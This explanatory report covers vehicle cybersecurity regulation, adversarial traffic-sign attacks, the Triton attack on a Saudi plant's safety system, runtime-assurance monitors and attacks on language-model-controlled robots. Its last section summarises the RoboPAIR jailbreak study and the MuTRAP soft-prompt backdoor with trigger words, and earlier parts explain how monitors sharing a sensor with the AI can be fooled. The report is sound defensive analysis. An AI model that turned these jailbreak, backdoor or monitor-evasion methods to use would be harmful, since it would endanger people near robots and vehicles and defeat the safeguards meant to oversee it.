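In the European Union, Regulation 155 has applied to new vehicle types since 6 July 2022 and to existing types since 7 July 2024. Small-series manufacturers had two more years in each case. The Vehicle Certification Agency gives the same 2022 starting date for Regulation 156, at first only for manufacturers whose updates change something covered by the car's approval. Its last deadline, in July 2029, is for vehicles that one company begins and another completes. VicOne says Great Britain has applied Regulation 155 to new vehicle types since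 1 June 2026.

GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023) lists 58 parties applying Regulation 155 in June 2023. A party that applies a UN regulation accepts approvals under it, but national or EU law determines whether a car must have one, so the figure does not show how many countries allow only approved cars to be sold. The United States does not belong to the agreement behind these regulations.

The European deadline in 2024 ended sales of several older models, although published lists differ. S&P Global Mobility, a market research company, confirmed five: the Porsche Boxster, 718 Cayman and Macan, and the Audi R8 and TT. DW, the German broadcaster, also names Volkswagen's Up and Transporter T6.1, and reports that Renault and Smart planned to stop making some older models. S&P Global Mobility estimates that adapting an existing model costs well over $1 million, even for a small car with few features,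 and that expense is hard to justify for a model near the end of production.

According to Cyber Daily, Volkswagen's brand chief Thomas Schäfer said the alternative was "a completely new electronics architecture", which would have been too expensive. But Volkswagen had stopped making the Up the year before, so the rule only ended the sale of remaining cars. Porsche blamed the EU's General Safety Regulation, the wider law that makes Regulation 155 compulsory in the EU. Autocar's *Porsche Macan to stay in UK as EU sales end* reports that the petrol Macan remained available in Britain, with the same electronics that Porsche had decided not to adapt for the EU.

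These withdrawals show that manufacturers take the regulation seriously, but not that the cars still on sale are harder to hack. Authorities receive test results and yearly reports of attacks, but Regulation 155 doesn't require them to publish this information, and they must keep a manufacturer's commercial secrets confidential. Outsiders therefore can't use these records to compare successful attacks before and after approval became compulsory.

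Even with the figures, the comparison would be difficult because newer cars have more connections to attack and may get more attention from security researchers. A compulsory search for open ports and weak network barriers will probably find some of them, but the effect of approval on risk has not been measured.

### Attacks that need no intrusion

An attacker can also make a car misread the road without breaking into it. In a 2018 experiment by Eykholt and colleagues, stickers on a stop sign fooled a research classifier in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of the video frames recorded from a moving vehicle. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs could consistently fool a commercial car's recognition system in real driving conditions.

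Attacks were much less successful in later tests on more cars. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which Ningfei Wang and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tested attacks from academic research on four commercial car models. Some attacks hid a real sign from the car, and others made it detect a sign that wasn't there. The success rate across 30 combinations was 6.67%. The attacks could work every time against one function of one car, but they failed against the others.

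Wang and colleagues suggest that sign memory may be a major reason. Many commercial systems keep a sign in memory once they have recognised it, at least until the car has passed the sign's position. An attacker therefore has to prevent every detection to hide a stop sign, but may need only one detection to make the car register a false sign.

A simplified calculation shows how large the difference could be. Suppose that the camera looks at a sign n times, and that an attack works on each look with probability p, independently of the other looks. Then

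chance of hiding a real sign = pⁿ

chance of creating a false one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a car looks at a sign 40 times, an attack that hides the sign on 95% of looks succeeds in only about 13% of drives, because it must work every time. An attack that creates a false sign on just 5% of looks succeeds in about 87% of drives, because it needs to work only once. Real cars won't match these figures, because successive pictures of a sign look alike and a system may need several consistent readings before it accepts one. Still, the calculation shows why an attack's high success rate on single photographs may be a poor guide to its success against a moving car.

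Sign memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because the only car the attacks fooled had it and the only car without it was not fooled. The cars also differed in their cameras and models, and four cars are too few to separate the causes.

The most recent tests on production cars are less reassuring. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to design pictures that people see as graffiti or advertising but cars recognise as signs. They tested a false 5 km/h speed limit and a false "Children Crossing" sign on cars from two leading brands, and the cars' displays showed the false sign in 97% of runs. One would expect this if sign memory makes it easier to create a false sign than to hide a real one.

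In this small trial, the researchers drove past the picture ten times in each scenario, on a sunny afternoon, and counted a success when the sign appeared on the dashboard or central screen. They tested braking only in a simulator, where a false stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs, while pictures from earlier methods never made it stop. The new picture worked from up to 30 metres away, compared with about 15 for one of the earlier ones, which gave the simulated car time to respond.

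People would sometimes notice such a picture. Ma and colleagues questioned 121 people, of whom only 21% thought that it showed a real sign of the type in question and only 41% thought that it was likely to appear in daily life. Defences had serious drawbacks. One reduced the attack's success rate to 44%, but the model then recognised only 4% of genuine signs, so a manufacturer could hardly use it in a car to resist a rare attack. With another, the model still recognised 97% of genuine signs, but the attack succeeded 83% of the time.

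Researchers keep finding new methods of attack. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) describes placing small infrared displays in front of traffic signs, which emit light that cameras detect but people can't see. Some research models still misread the sign at 10 metres, which would leave little time to react. The Decoder reports that the words "Turn left" led a driving model that can read text to begin a turn despite the risk of a collision. The researchers tested that attack in simulations and on a robotic vehicle. Neither study tested a production car.

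Such laboratory results can exaggerate the danger. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work in which attacks that caused more than 70% of objects to go undetected could still fail to affect the car when the full system, including object tracking and route planning, was running. But it also cites an attack on lane centring that used patches on the road surface to push a car out of its lane before a driver could react, so even a driver who is watching the road cannot prevent every such accident.

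Additional sensors can help. According to The Drive, Mobileye, which makes driver assistance systems, compares camera, radar and lidar and follows the majority. Its system also uses information from other vehicles, so it gives less weight to a new sign that they have ignored. The majority vote should help against a phantom obstacle, but radar can't read the number on a speed limit sign, so information from other vehicles is probably the better protection for signs, at least on roads where enough vehicles have already driven. *SoK* (2026), a survey of 20 methods for attacking a car's perception, warns that combining sensors also creates new ways to attack. It found no comprehensive evaluation of these attacks in changing real-world conditions.

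### The gap between the standards

A sign that someone has designed to fool a camera fits badly into the rules for cars, which divide cybersecurity from safety.

| Document | What it mainly covers | How it applies to a sign designed to fool the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation 155 and ISO/SAE 21434 | Cyberattacks on vehicles | The manufacturer should consider the risk if it is relevant, but the regulation's threat list does not mention altered signs |
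| ISO 26262 | Faults and malfunctions | The camera and computer may be working exactly as their makers intended |
| ISO 21448 | Limits of sensors and AI, and misuse by drivers | Naturally confusing signs fall within it, but it leaves deliberate attacks to cybersecurity standards |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI in vehicles | A model can meet an error target on ordinary signs and still fail on one designed to fool it |

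The threat list in Regulation 155 does not include altered road signs. The closest entries are interference with sensors and tampering with the information a sensor collects, for which the example is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. The matching countermeasures are controls on remote access and measures against unauthorised access, neither of which helps when the attacker never touches the car. The annex also suggests comparing data from different sources, which could expose a false sign, but it lists this under the falsification of data such as mileage. In 2023 UNECE's vehicle forum revised the explanations and examples of spoofing, meaning the use of false messages or data, but did not add altered signs.

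Manufacturers must still consider "any other relevant risk" and find another countermeasure if the listed ones are inadequate. An authority could reasonably ask for tests with altered signs. But a manufacturer might rate the impact as only moderate, assuming that the driver will notice the mistake. In the table above, that keeps the risk at 3 or below, and the authority would have less reason to include it in the sample tests. The rating would then depend on how well people supervise automated cars.

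ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) describes its forerunner as a way to manage the performance limits of sensors and AI, as well as misuse by drivers. A manufacturer following this approach would test the car with signs that are dirty, faded or partly hidden by branches, and might well include random graffiti. If an attacker carefully designs the graffiti, the car faces much the same problem, but a different standard applies and a different team of engineers is often responsible.

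ISO/PAS 8800 adapts the two safety standards to machine learning. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes how the specification assigns safety requirements to the AI system within the wider development process. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), it moves the focus from the program to the data and tools used to build it, and assumes that engineers have already turned the acceptable risk for the whole car into targets such as error rates. But a model that meets such a target by misreading only one ordinary sign in a million could still misread the same doctored sign every time a car passes.

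Responsibility for the sign itself is also unclear. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* notes that ISO/SAE 21434 has no specific requirements for autonomous vehicles or road infrastructure. A carmaker can't inspect every sign or remove a picture from a billboard. In an early case, Tencent's Keen Security Lab misled Tesla's Autopilot with small changes to the road. Experts quoted in FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road* said the attack lay outside the accepted scope of attacks on autonomous vehicles. That view is hard to defend for a car that steers using cameras. The most practical remedy would be for authorities to add altered signs and other sensor tricks to the threat list, and to test whether the car as a whole responds safely.

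### The American approach

The United States does not require cybersecurity approval before a car goes on sale. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards. The national road safety regulator publishes voluntary cybersecurity guidance and can act when a security flaw amounts to a safety defect. The Jeep recall showed that this can work quickly, but only after someone has found the flaw in cars already on the road. Weeks later, Fiat Chrysler recalled another 7,810 vehicles for a similar update, according to Fortune.

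A newer US rule is binding but deals with a different danger. It restricts Chinese and Russian technology in connected passenger vehicles under 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes). The rule, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), covers automated driving software and the systems that connect a car to the outside world. The software restrictions begin with model year 2027 and the hardware restrictions with model year 2030. Manufacturers with sufficient links to China or Russia can't sell new connected cars containing this technology in the United States, even if they build the cars in the country. Other manufacturers and importers have to declare each year that they comply, according to a BIS summary.

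The American rule could make it harder for a hostile government to plant a backdoor through a supplier or to order a company to misuse its access to a fleet, but it doesn't address poor design. An American company can sell a car with an open port like the Jeep's without breaking the rule, and an altered sign works just as well on a car with no Chinese parts. Regulation 155 covers how well the manufacturer has managed a supplier's risks, while the American rule mostly concerns who controls the supplier, so each could catch problems that the other misses.

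The American rule also has exceptions. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reports that BIS has issued three general authorisations, which let importers carry out certain activities without individual permission. DLA Piper (2026) explains that software components from before 17 March 2026 are exempt as long as no company under Chinese or Russian control maintains or alters them afterwards. This spares manufacturers from replacing years of old code at once, but any existing backdoor could remain. The exemption also complicates repairs, because a component loses it if the original Chinese developer fixes even an ordinary flaw. To keep the exemption, the carmaker has to find someone else who understands the code well enough to repair it.

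## The attack on a Saudi plant's safety system and the case for independent safeguards

Regulation 155 doesn't require cars to have an independent safety layer, but refineries and chemical plants have used such layers for decades. In 2017 intruders got into the safety system at Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. Their malware, which analysts call Triton, Trisis or HatMan, targeted the controllers that shut the plant down in an emergency.

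The attack did not involve AI, as far as the published accounts show. The safety controllers followed rules that engineers had written. The case still matters because engineers propose a separate safety layer as the main safeguard for plants run by learned models, and Triton shows how an attacker can defeat one.

### How far the intruders got

A plant's ordinary control system adjusts valves, pumps and heaters to keep production running. A separate safety system shuts equipment down when it detects dangerous conditions, such as excessive pressure. Petro Rabigh used Triconex safety controllers, made by Schneider Electric, to protect equipment including the burners and the sulphur recovery equipment. A malfunction there could have caused explosions and released toxic gas, according to Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*. Dragos'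 *TRISIS Malware* (2017), a report by an industrial security company, explains that each controller has three processors, which run the same program and vote on what to do. If one disagrees with the other two, the controller takes it out of service.

The intruders were in the company's office network by May 2017. Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) attributes the breach to a badly configured firewall. From the office network they reached a server that stored plant data, and used stolen passwords to log in to an engineering workstation connected to the safety controllers. On 2 June they loaded an early version of Triton onto one controller, which shut down part of the plant within minutes.

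Nobody recognised this as an attack. Julian Gutmanis, who later helped investigate, blamed Schneider for treating it as a mechanical failure. In Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019), Schneider replied that the plant had removed the processors and sent them to Schneider's laboratory, and that disconnecting the power had erased their memory. The erasure is plausible because Triton existed only in the controller's working memory. But E&E News reports that Schneider's specialists also ran tests at the plant. Whoever was at fault, the intruders had two more months to improve their malware.

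On 4 August they installed a new version, which spread to other safety controllers. Six of them shut down, and the plant did not fully recover for ten days.

### Why the plant shut down instead of exploding

The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) says that bugs in Triton caused an anomaly, which the controllers detected before putting the plant into a safe state. Idaho National Laboratory adds that the program code in the redundant processors had failed a validation check. The controllers' self-checks therefore worked, but only against faulty malware. Triton also contained code to disable a different check, which compares the software in memory with the permanent copy, so the attackers clearly understood this kind of defence.

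E&E News describes the August shutdown as a last-gasp effort to prevent a gas release and explosion. Its own account makes that doubtful, because the engineers on duty saw nothing unusual on their screens or in the plant. ICS-CERT's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017), an analysis by the US government's industrial cybersecurity team, notes that safety systems don't directly control the process. Disabling one does not disrupt a plant that is running normally. To cause a disaster, the attackers would also have had to push the plant into a dangerous condition, or wait for one to arise.

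The attackers may have been able to do both, since they had also breached the ordinary control system. Dragos thought that deliberate destruction would still require detailed knowledge of the plant, and that other protections would probably limit the damage. The security company Mandiant, which investigated, had only "moderate confidence" that the attackers were developing a way to cause physical damage, according to Security Affairs' *New Triton malware detected in attacks against a Critical Infrastructure operator*. Mandiant concluded that they had shut the plant down by accident.

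### The key switch

Each Triconex controller has a switch that staff turn with a physical key. The controller accepts new programs when the switch is set to PROGRAM, but not when it is set to RUN or REMOTE. Dragos found that the plant had left the key in PROGRAM while the equipment was operating. According to the US indictment, some controllers were already in program mode while others needed someone to turn a key first, and the intruders each time chose one that was already in program mode.

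Idaho National Laboratory says instead that the attackers turned the key to PROGRAM on 4 August. That is hard to believe, since they were working remotely and investigators came to doubt early suspicions of an insider. The laboratory also reports that operators saw alarms from the controllers while the attackers were installing Triton but dismissed them as routine, because plant procedures only required staff to acknowledge such alarms once a day.

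The intruders could not have installed Triton if the key had been in RUN, even though the malware exploited a flaw in the controller's software that Schneider didn't yet know about. The company fixed the flaw in June 2018. But ICS-CERT found that once Triton was installed, the attackers could send it commands whatever the key's position, so turning the key back to RUN would not have helped. Engineers also have to turn the key out of RUN from time to time to reprogram safety controllers, and a patient intruder can wait for that. Proper use of the key is still an excellent thing to mandate, since it costs almost nothing and an inspector can check the key's position by looking.

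### The American attribution

In October 2018 the security company FireEye, which then owned Mandiant, linked the attack to TsNIIKhM, a Moscow research institute. It admitted that it had no specific evidence that the institute had built Triton. In October 2020 the US Treasury said that the institute had built tools that made the attack possible (RFE/RL, 2020).

In March 2022, the U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* that a grand jury had indicted Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at the institute. Prosecutors allege that he and others wanted to be able to damage the refinery and injure people nearby, and that in 2018 they tried unsuccessfully to hack an American company that ran similar plants. No court has tested these claims. A week after the announcement, the Treasury imposed sanctions on Gladkikh and the institute's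 leaders, according to CyberScoop's *Treasury sanctions Russian research center blamed for Trisis malware*.

Miller, Brubaker and colleagues (2019) confirmed in *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping* that the group behind the Petro Rabigh attack had broken into a second industrial facility. Plant designers therefore can't dismiss an attack on a safety system as an isolated event, although Triton worked only on particular versions of one controller.

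### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 is its counterpart for process plants such as refineries. Both use four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a system that has to act no more than once a year, the level depends on how likely the system is to fail when needed.

| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Reduction in risk |
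|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

A system usually fails when needed because something broke earlier and nobody noticed. Suppose that hidden faults occur at a rate of 0.002 a year and that engineers test the system once a year, finding and repairing every fault. On average, a fault will have existed for half a year before the test, so the probability of failure at any given moment is about

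0.002 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.001.

This is on the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3. If the ordinary control system lets a dangerous situation develop once in ten years, the expected number of accidents is

0.1 dangerous situations a year × 0.001 = 0.0001 accidents a year,

or one in 10,000 years. The figure of one in ten years is realistic. Both standards stop designers from assuming that an ordinary control system, which nobody has built to safety standards, fails dangerously less often than 0.00001 times an hour. That is about once in 11 years. The rule suits learned controllers well, because a company can't avoid the need for a safety layer by claiming that its AI hardly ever makes mistakes.

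The calculation also assumes that the control system and the safety system fail independently. IEC 61511 therefore requires designers to look for common causes of failure. Unless the control system itself meets the safety standard, they must also keep it separate enough that it can't compromise the safety system. Dragos notes that many plants put both systems on the same network to save money on wiring and support, and that some share sensor readings between them. An intruder on the shared network can then attack the safety system directly.

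### When the attacker also causes the emergency

An attacker who controls both systems can disable the safety layer and then create the emergency it was meant to handle. The probability of 0.001, which describes random hidden faults, no longer applies. A more realistic formula adds a second term:

accidents a year = d × p + a × c

Here d is the yearly rate of ordinary dangerous situations, p is the probability that the safety system fails when needed, a is the yearly rate of serious attacks, and c is the probability that an attack both disables the safety system and causes an emergency. Suppose the plant suffers one serious attack in ten years and one in ten such attacks succeeds. The figures are invented, but they show how different remedies compare.

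| Situation | Ordinary accidents a year | Accidents from attacks a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| One serious attack in ten years | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0101 |
| The same, with a safety system ten times as reliable | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0.01001 |
| The same as the second row, with a mechanical relief valve that fails 1% of the time | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.000101 |

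Attacks make an accident about 100 times as likely, and a more reliable safety system hardly reduces that risk. A much cruder relief valve returns the risk to its level without attacks, because the valve is controlled by a spring, which an intruder can't reprogram. This works only if the danger is excess pressure and the valve is large enough to relieve it.

Disabling a safety system can lead to an accident even if the attacker doesn't cause the emergency. A plant that has one dangerous situation every ten years would have about a 1 in 60 chance of an accident if malware silently disabled its safety system for two months, the time between the shutdowns at Petro Rabigh. With a working safety system, the chance would be about 1 in 60,000.

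### Zones and security levels

IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial cybersecurity, is meant to reduce the chance that one intrusion reaches everything. Designers divide a plant into zones, groups of equipment with similar security needs, and control the connections between them, called conduits. Safety equipment should have its own zone. If designers can't separate it from other equipment, they must treat the whole zone as safety equipment.

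Each zone has a target security level based on the kind of attacker it should resist. Level 1 covers accidental or casual misuse, and level 2 covers deliberate attacks by people with simple methods and few resources. Level 3 covers attackers who use sophisticated methods and know about industrial systems. Level 4 covers attackers who also have extensive resources and strong motivation. If the American account is right, Petro Rabigh faced attackers at level 4, or at least level 3.

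A controller can meet SIL 3 because its parts rarely break and still have a low security level. ICS-CERT found that the protocol for programming the Triconex controllers required no authentication or encryption. Since 2016, IEC 61511 has required a security risk assessment for safety systems, but a plant must act on the assessment to stop an intruder.

IEC 62443 distinguishes between the security level a plant aims for, the level its equipment can support and the level it achieves. Protection depends on the achieved level, which can change whenever someone alters a firewall. Gutmanis told Dark Reading that the plant had a secure architecture "on paper", but the intruders got through a badly configured buffer zone between the office and plant networks.

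Dragos describes stronger designs in which the control system can read data from the safety system but can't change anything in it. A firewall can enforce this, or a data diode can do so in hardware by letting data travel in only one direction. Engineers then have to walk to the safety workstation to make changes, which is a small inconvenience because such changes should be rare. These designs are probably worth making compulsory for any plant that could poison people nearby.

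### A simple monitor for a learned controller

A learned controller needs a similar arrangement, because nobody can test it in every situation it might meet. In the 1990s the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture, which lets engineers use a complicated controller without having to prove that it is always safe. It has three parts:

- a complex controller, which normally runs the machine and may be a learned model
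- a simple controller, which performs less well but which engineers can verify
- a monitor, which decides when the simple controller must take over

In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose advanced flight controller has a backup based on the 747's older, simpler control rules.

The monitor must act before the machine becomes unsafe. Engineers first work out the recoverable region R, the set of all conditions from which the simple controller can still keep the machine safe. If the monitor checks the machine every T seconds, it can leave the complex controller in charge only when

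every condition the machine could reach within T seconds lies in R.

This has to hold whatever the complex controller commands. If it does, the simple controller will still be able to bring the machine to safety at the next check. The proof assumes nothing about how the AI works, so it covers a model that an attacker has poisoned as well as one that simply performs badly. It does assume that the monitor has accurate information about the machine's condition and a correct model of its physics, and that nobody has tampered with the monitor or the simple controller.

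Engineers call this general approach runtime assurance. ASTM International's standard practice for aircraft, F3269, first published in 2017 and revised in 2021, describes how to use it to keep complex functions within safe limits. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in AI-controlled robots, recommends using it together with hardware safeguards. It argues that filters designed for chatbots can't tell whether a harmless-sounding instruction will lead to a dangerous movement. Filters that check a robot's plan before it moves apply a related idea. The 2025 guidance from allied security agencies on AI in industrial control systems also calls for failsafe mechanisms.

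### A braking example

Consider a driverless delivery vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. It can brake at 5 m/s², and 0.2 seconds pass between the monitor's decision and the start of braking. The distance it needs is

speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking) = 10 × 0.2 + 10² ÷ (2 × 5) = 2 + 10 = 12 metres.

The monitor must therefore take over at least 12 metres before the obstacle, plus a margin for the time between checks. The AI's sophistication doesn't change this distance, but road conditions do. If rain halves the braking to 2.5 m/s², the vehicle needs 22 metres. A monitor that still waits until 12 metres will let it hit the obstacle at about 7 m/s.

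The calculation also depends on an accurate distance. If the monitor uses the same sensor as the AI, and an attacker makes the obstacle appear farther away than it is, the monitor will brake too late, because the obstacle will already be closer than 12 metres when the sensor reads 12.

| How much farther away the obstacle appears | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 0 metres | 0 m/s (the vehicle just stops in time) |
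| 1 metre | 3.2 m/s |
| 5 metres | 7.1 m/s |
| 10 metres or more | 10 m/s |

Even an error of one metre causes a collision at more than 11 km/h. Even if the monitor's software is perfect and its proof correct, it applies the proof to a false distance. Feng and colleagues likewise note that a false lidar signal can impair obstacle detection and cause a collision. A shared sensor can cause the kind of common-cause failure that designers must look for under IEC 61511.

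One remedy is to give the monitor its own radar and have it act on whichever sensor reports the nearer obstacle. An attacker then has to deceive both sensors to cause a collision, but false alarms become more likely because deceiving either one can stop the vehicle. If the monitor acted only when both sensors agreed, it would raise fewer false alarms, but an attacker could hide an obstacle by deceiving either sensor. Requiring two out of three sensors to agree is a common compromise. It works best when the sensors are of different types, since one trick may fool three identical cameras. Similarly, the three processors in a Triconex controller can outvote a random fault in one of them, but not malware that runs correctly on all three.

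### Tests of runtime assurance

The best evidence that an automatic takeover can save lives comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began installing in its F-16 fighters in 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain and, if the human pilot is about to hit the ground, takes over and climbs. By 2019 the Air Force credited it with saving at least seven pilots. This is strong evidence because the pilots would very probably have died without the system, but nobody was trying to deceive it.

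Results with autonomous drones are more mixed. In 2019, Ankush Desai and colleagues tested a runtime assurance system called SOTER by flying a simulated drone for 104 hours, over about 1,500 kilometres. The safe controller took over and avoided a possible failure 109 times, and the complex controller remained in charge for more than 96% of the time. The drone still crashed 34 times. In each case the monitor's decision was correct, but the computer did not run the safe controller soon enough. A plant's safety system that failed that often would not reach even SIL 1, which allows at most one failure in ten. The problem was the computer's scheduling, not the theory, so a proof about the controller is not enough unless the computer also runs it on time. A computer that guarantees response times should do much better.

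In 2012 Sibin Mohan, Sha and colleagues tested Simplex against intruders. They moved the monitor and the simple controller onto separate trusted hardware, which also measured how long the main controller's program took to run. Control programs have very regular timing, so injected code can be detected by the delay it causes. In an experiment with an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a motor balances it, their system detected an intrusion within 0.6 microseconds. Even an intruder with full control of the main computer could not make the pendulum fall. That comes close to the protection Petro Rabigh needed, but a pendulum is much simpler than a refinery, and a false sensor reading wouldn't change the program's timing in an obvious way.

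Testing alone can rarely prove a very low probability of failure. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 emergencies, engineers would need about 3,000 realistic tests without a failure. They can work out much of a relief valve's behaviour by analysing its design, but they have no equivalent analysis for a large neural network.

### What AI may do inside a safety function

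Standards have been cautious about using AI in the safety layer. IEC 61508, last revised in 2010, advises against using AI to correct faults in software at SIL 2 or above. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, is more detailed and classifies AI by how it can affect a safety function.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions | A camera model stops a press when it sees a hand |
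| A2 | Part of the safety system, but can't make its decisions | A model looks for signs of wear in a safety controller |
| B1 and B2 | Used only to develop the safety system, with or without automatic decisions | A model helps engineers write or test the software |
| C | Outside the safety system, but can affect it indirectly | A learned controller causes more emergencies |
| D | Separate enough that it can't affect the safety system | A model forecasts sales on an isolated network |

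The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assess Class I with existing safety standards. They can't fully assess Class II that way, but they can identify the properties the system needs and find other methods to demonstrate them. For Class III, no such methods are known. A small model with a few inputs might fall into Class I or II, while a large neural network that processes camera images is much harder to justify. The report doesn't ban AI from safety functions, but it suggests ways to limit the danger, including a supervision function that keeps the AI within safe limits and a backup that doesn't use AI.

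Most learned controllers in industrial plants would be at level C, where the risk is easy to underestimate. If a new AI controller causes a dangerous situation once a year instead of once in ten years, the accident rate rises tenfold even though the safety system hasn't changed. A model that learns with a safety monitor switched on may also come to rely on it, as Nathaniel Hamilton and colleagues found in 2022 that simulated agents sometimes did. Companies should therefore record how often the safety layer intervenes, and treat an increase as a reason to remove the AI even if nobody has been hurt.

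A technical report can only inform and advise. Its successor, the three-part technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, covers requirements, guidance and examples. Requirements would give an assessor something firmer to check, but the assessor still can't verify a large neural network if researchers haven't found a method. Until they do, it is safest to keep such a model outside the safety system, with a simpler device able to overrule it.

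### Needless stops and missing safe states

Safety layers that act early will sometimes act when nothing is wrong. Idaho National Laboratory estimates that the ten-day outage at Petro Rabigh cost about $938,000 in revenue. This looks far too low, because according to E&E News the company sells more than $9 billion worth of products a year, or about $1 million an hour. Even if the shutdown affected only part of the complex, the real cost was probably much higher. A manager who faces such losses has a strong reason to make the monitor less sensitive or switch it off.

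Stopping a refinery can also be dangerous because it then has to be restarted, and start-ups are among its riskiest operations. The explosion that killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 happened while workers were restarting a unit. An attacker who can trigger false alarms may therefore endanger people as well as waste money. Dragos considered a forced shutdown the most likely use of an attack on a safety system.

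Engineers can reduce needless stops by giving the monitor more information. The delivery vehicle needs a gap of 12 metres if the obstacle is stationary. If it is following another vehicle at the same speed, and both can brake equally hard, it needs only the 2 metres it covers during the delay. But the monitor then has to recognise a moving vehicle and estimate its speed and braking. Each added measurement is another that an attacker can falsify, and it makes the monitor harder to verify.

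Some machines have no simple safe state. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and some chemical reactions overheat if the cooling or stirring stops. The simple controller then has to do more, such as fly to a clear landing site or add a chemical that slows the reaction. A drone's backup controller might need a map, a position, a wind estimate and enough battery power to reach the site. If it gets its position from the same GPS signal as the AI, an attacker who falsifies that signal can misdirect the emergency landing.

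## Robots run by language models

A refinery's safety system guards against a short list of hazards, such as excess pressure. A robot that takes spoken requests can do so many things that nobody can list every dangerous one in advance. Cutting, for example, is safe or dangerous depending on what the robot cuts.

A robot follows the same chain from sensor to actuator as a self-driving car. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI-controlled robots, describes two kinds of model that can choose a robot's actions. A language model can select from skills that engineers have already programmed, such as grabbing an object. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements.

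Suppose someone asks a robot with a language-model planner to cut an apple. The model writes a six-step plan: find the apple, pick it up, put it on the cutting board, find the knife, grab the knife, cut the apple. Ordinary software then carries out the steps one by one. If the model writes "cut hand" as the last step, the software will try to do that too, unless something checks the plan first.

Attackers can cause such a change because the model cannot reliably distinguish instructions from other information, a weakness that prompt injection exploits. In a vision-language-action model, any part of the camera image can affect the robot's movement, including a poster on the wall. Companies train language models to refuse harmful requests, but that training mainly concerns what the models write. An instruction to walk forward one metre looks harmless in writing but can injure someone standing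 in the robot's way.

### RoboPAIR

Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania (2024) showed how easily such refusals fail. Their paper, *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, introduced RoboPAIR, a program that searches for jailbreaks, wordings that get a model to do what its makers trained it to refuse. One language model writes a request and the robot's model answers. Two other models score the answer, one for how harmful it is and the other for whether the robot could carry out the commands in it. The first model uses the scores to improve its request, for up to ten rounds.

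The researchers tried seven harmful tasks, five times each, on three systems. They had full access to Dolphins, an Nvidia model for self-driving cars, and partial access to a planner based on GPT-4o that controlled a small wheeled robot called the Jackal. They could reach the third system, a Go2 robot dog from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree, only through voice commands.

| Method | Dolphins | Jackal | Go2 |
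|---|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 5 of 35 | 1 of 35 | 3 of 35 |
| Asking again with less detail after a refusal | 35 of 35 | 32 of 35 | 34 of 35 |
| Putting the request in a fixed template | 33 of 35 | 30 of 35 | 31 of 35 |
| An earlier program designed for chatbots | 9 of 35 | 5 of 35 | 17 of 35 |
| RoboPAIR | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

RoboPAIR's perfect score attracted the most attention, but the result in the second row is more worrying because the attack required no special software. Anyone who rephrased a request had a good chance of success.

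The successful attacks varied in how dangerous they were. Dolphins only wrote driving plans, and no car followed them. The Go2 moved, but when it "delivered a bomb" it carried no bomb, walked a metre and sat down. The most serious result was that the researchers switched off the Go2's obstacle avoidance through the language model. A protection that the model can disable isn't an independent safety layer, because one successful jailbreak defeats both the model's refusals and the protection. Newer models may refuse more often than the old ones tested, but a better model wouldn't correct that design mistake.

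### Backdoors in the planner

A backdoor lets the attacker tamper with the robot in advance, whereas RoboPAIR relies on persuading it. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) tested a backdoor that leaves the main language model unchanged. Many robots could share a model on a central server, with each kind of robot adding its own soft prompt, a small set of learned numbers that adapts the model to a setting such as kitchens. The attacker poisons the soft prompt by supplying its training data or getting into the training process. For the attack to work, someone must later include a trigger word in a request.

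The team presented the work at IROS 2026, a robotics conference. They tested seven open models, training them on 5,000 household examples plus poisoned copies of 10% of those examples for each of two triggers. The attack scored between 97.3% and 100%. Without a trigger, at least 99.4% of the plans counted as free of harmful steps.

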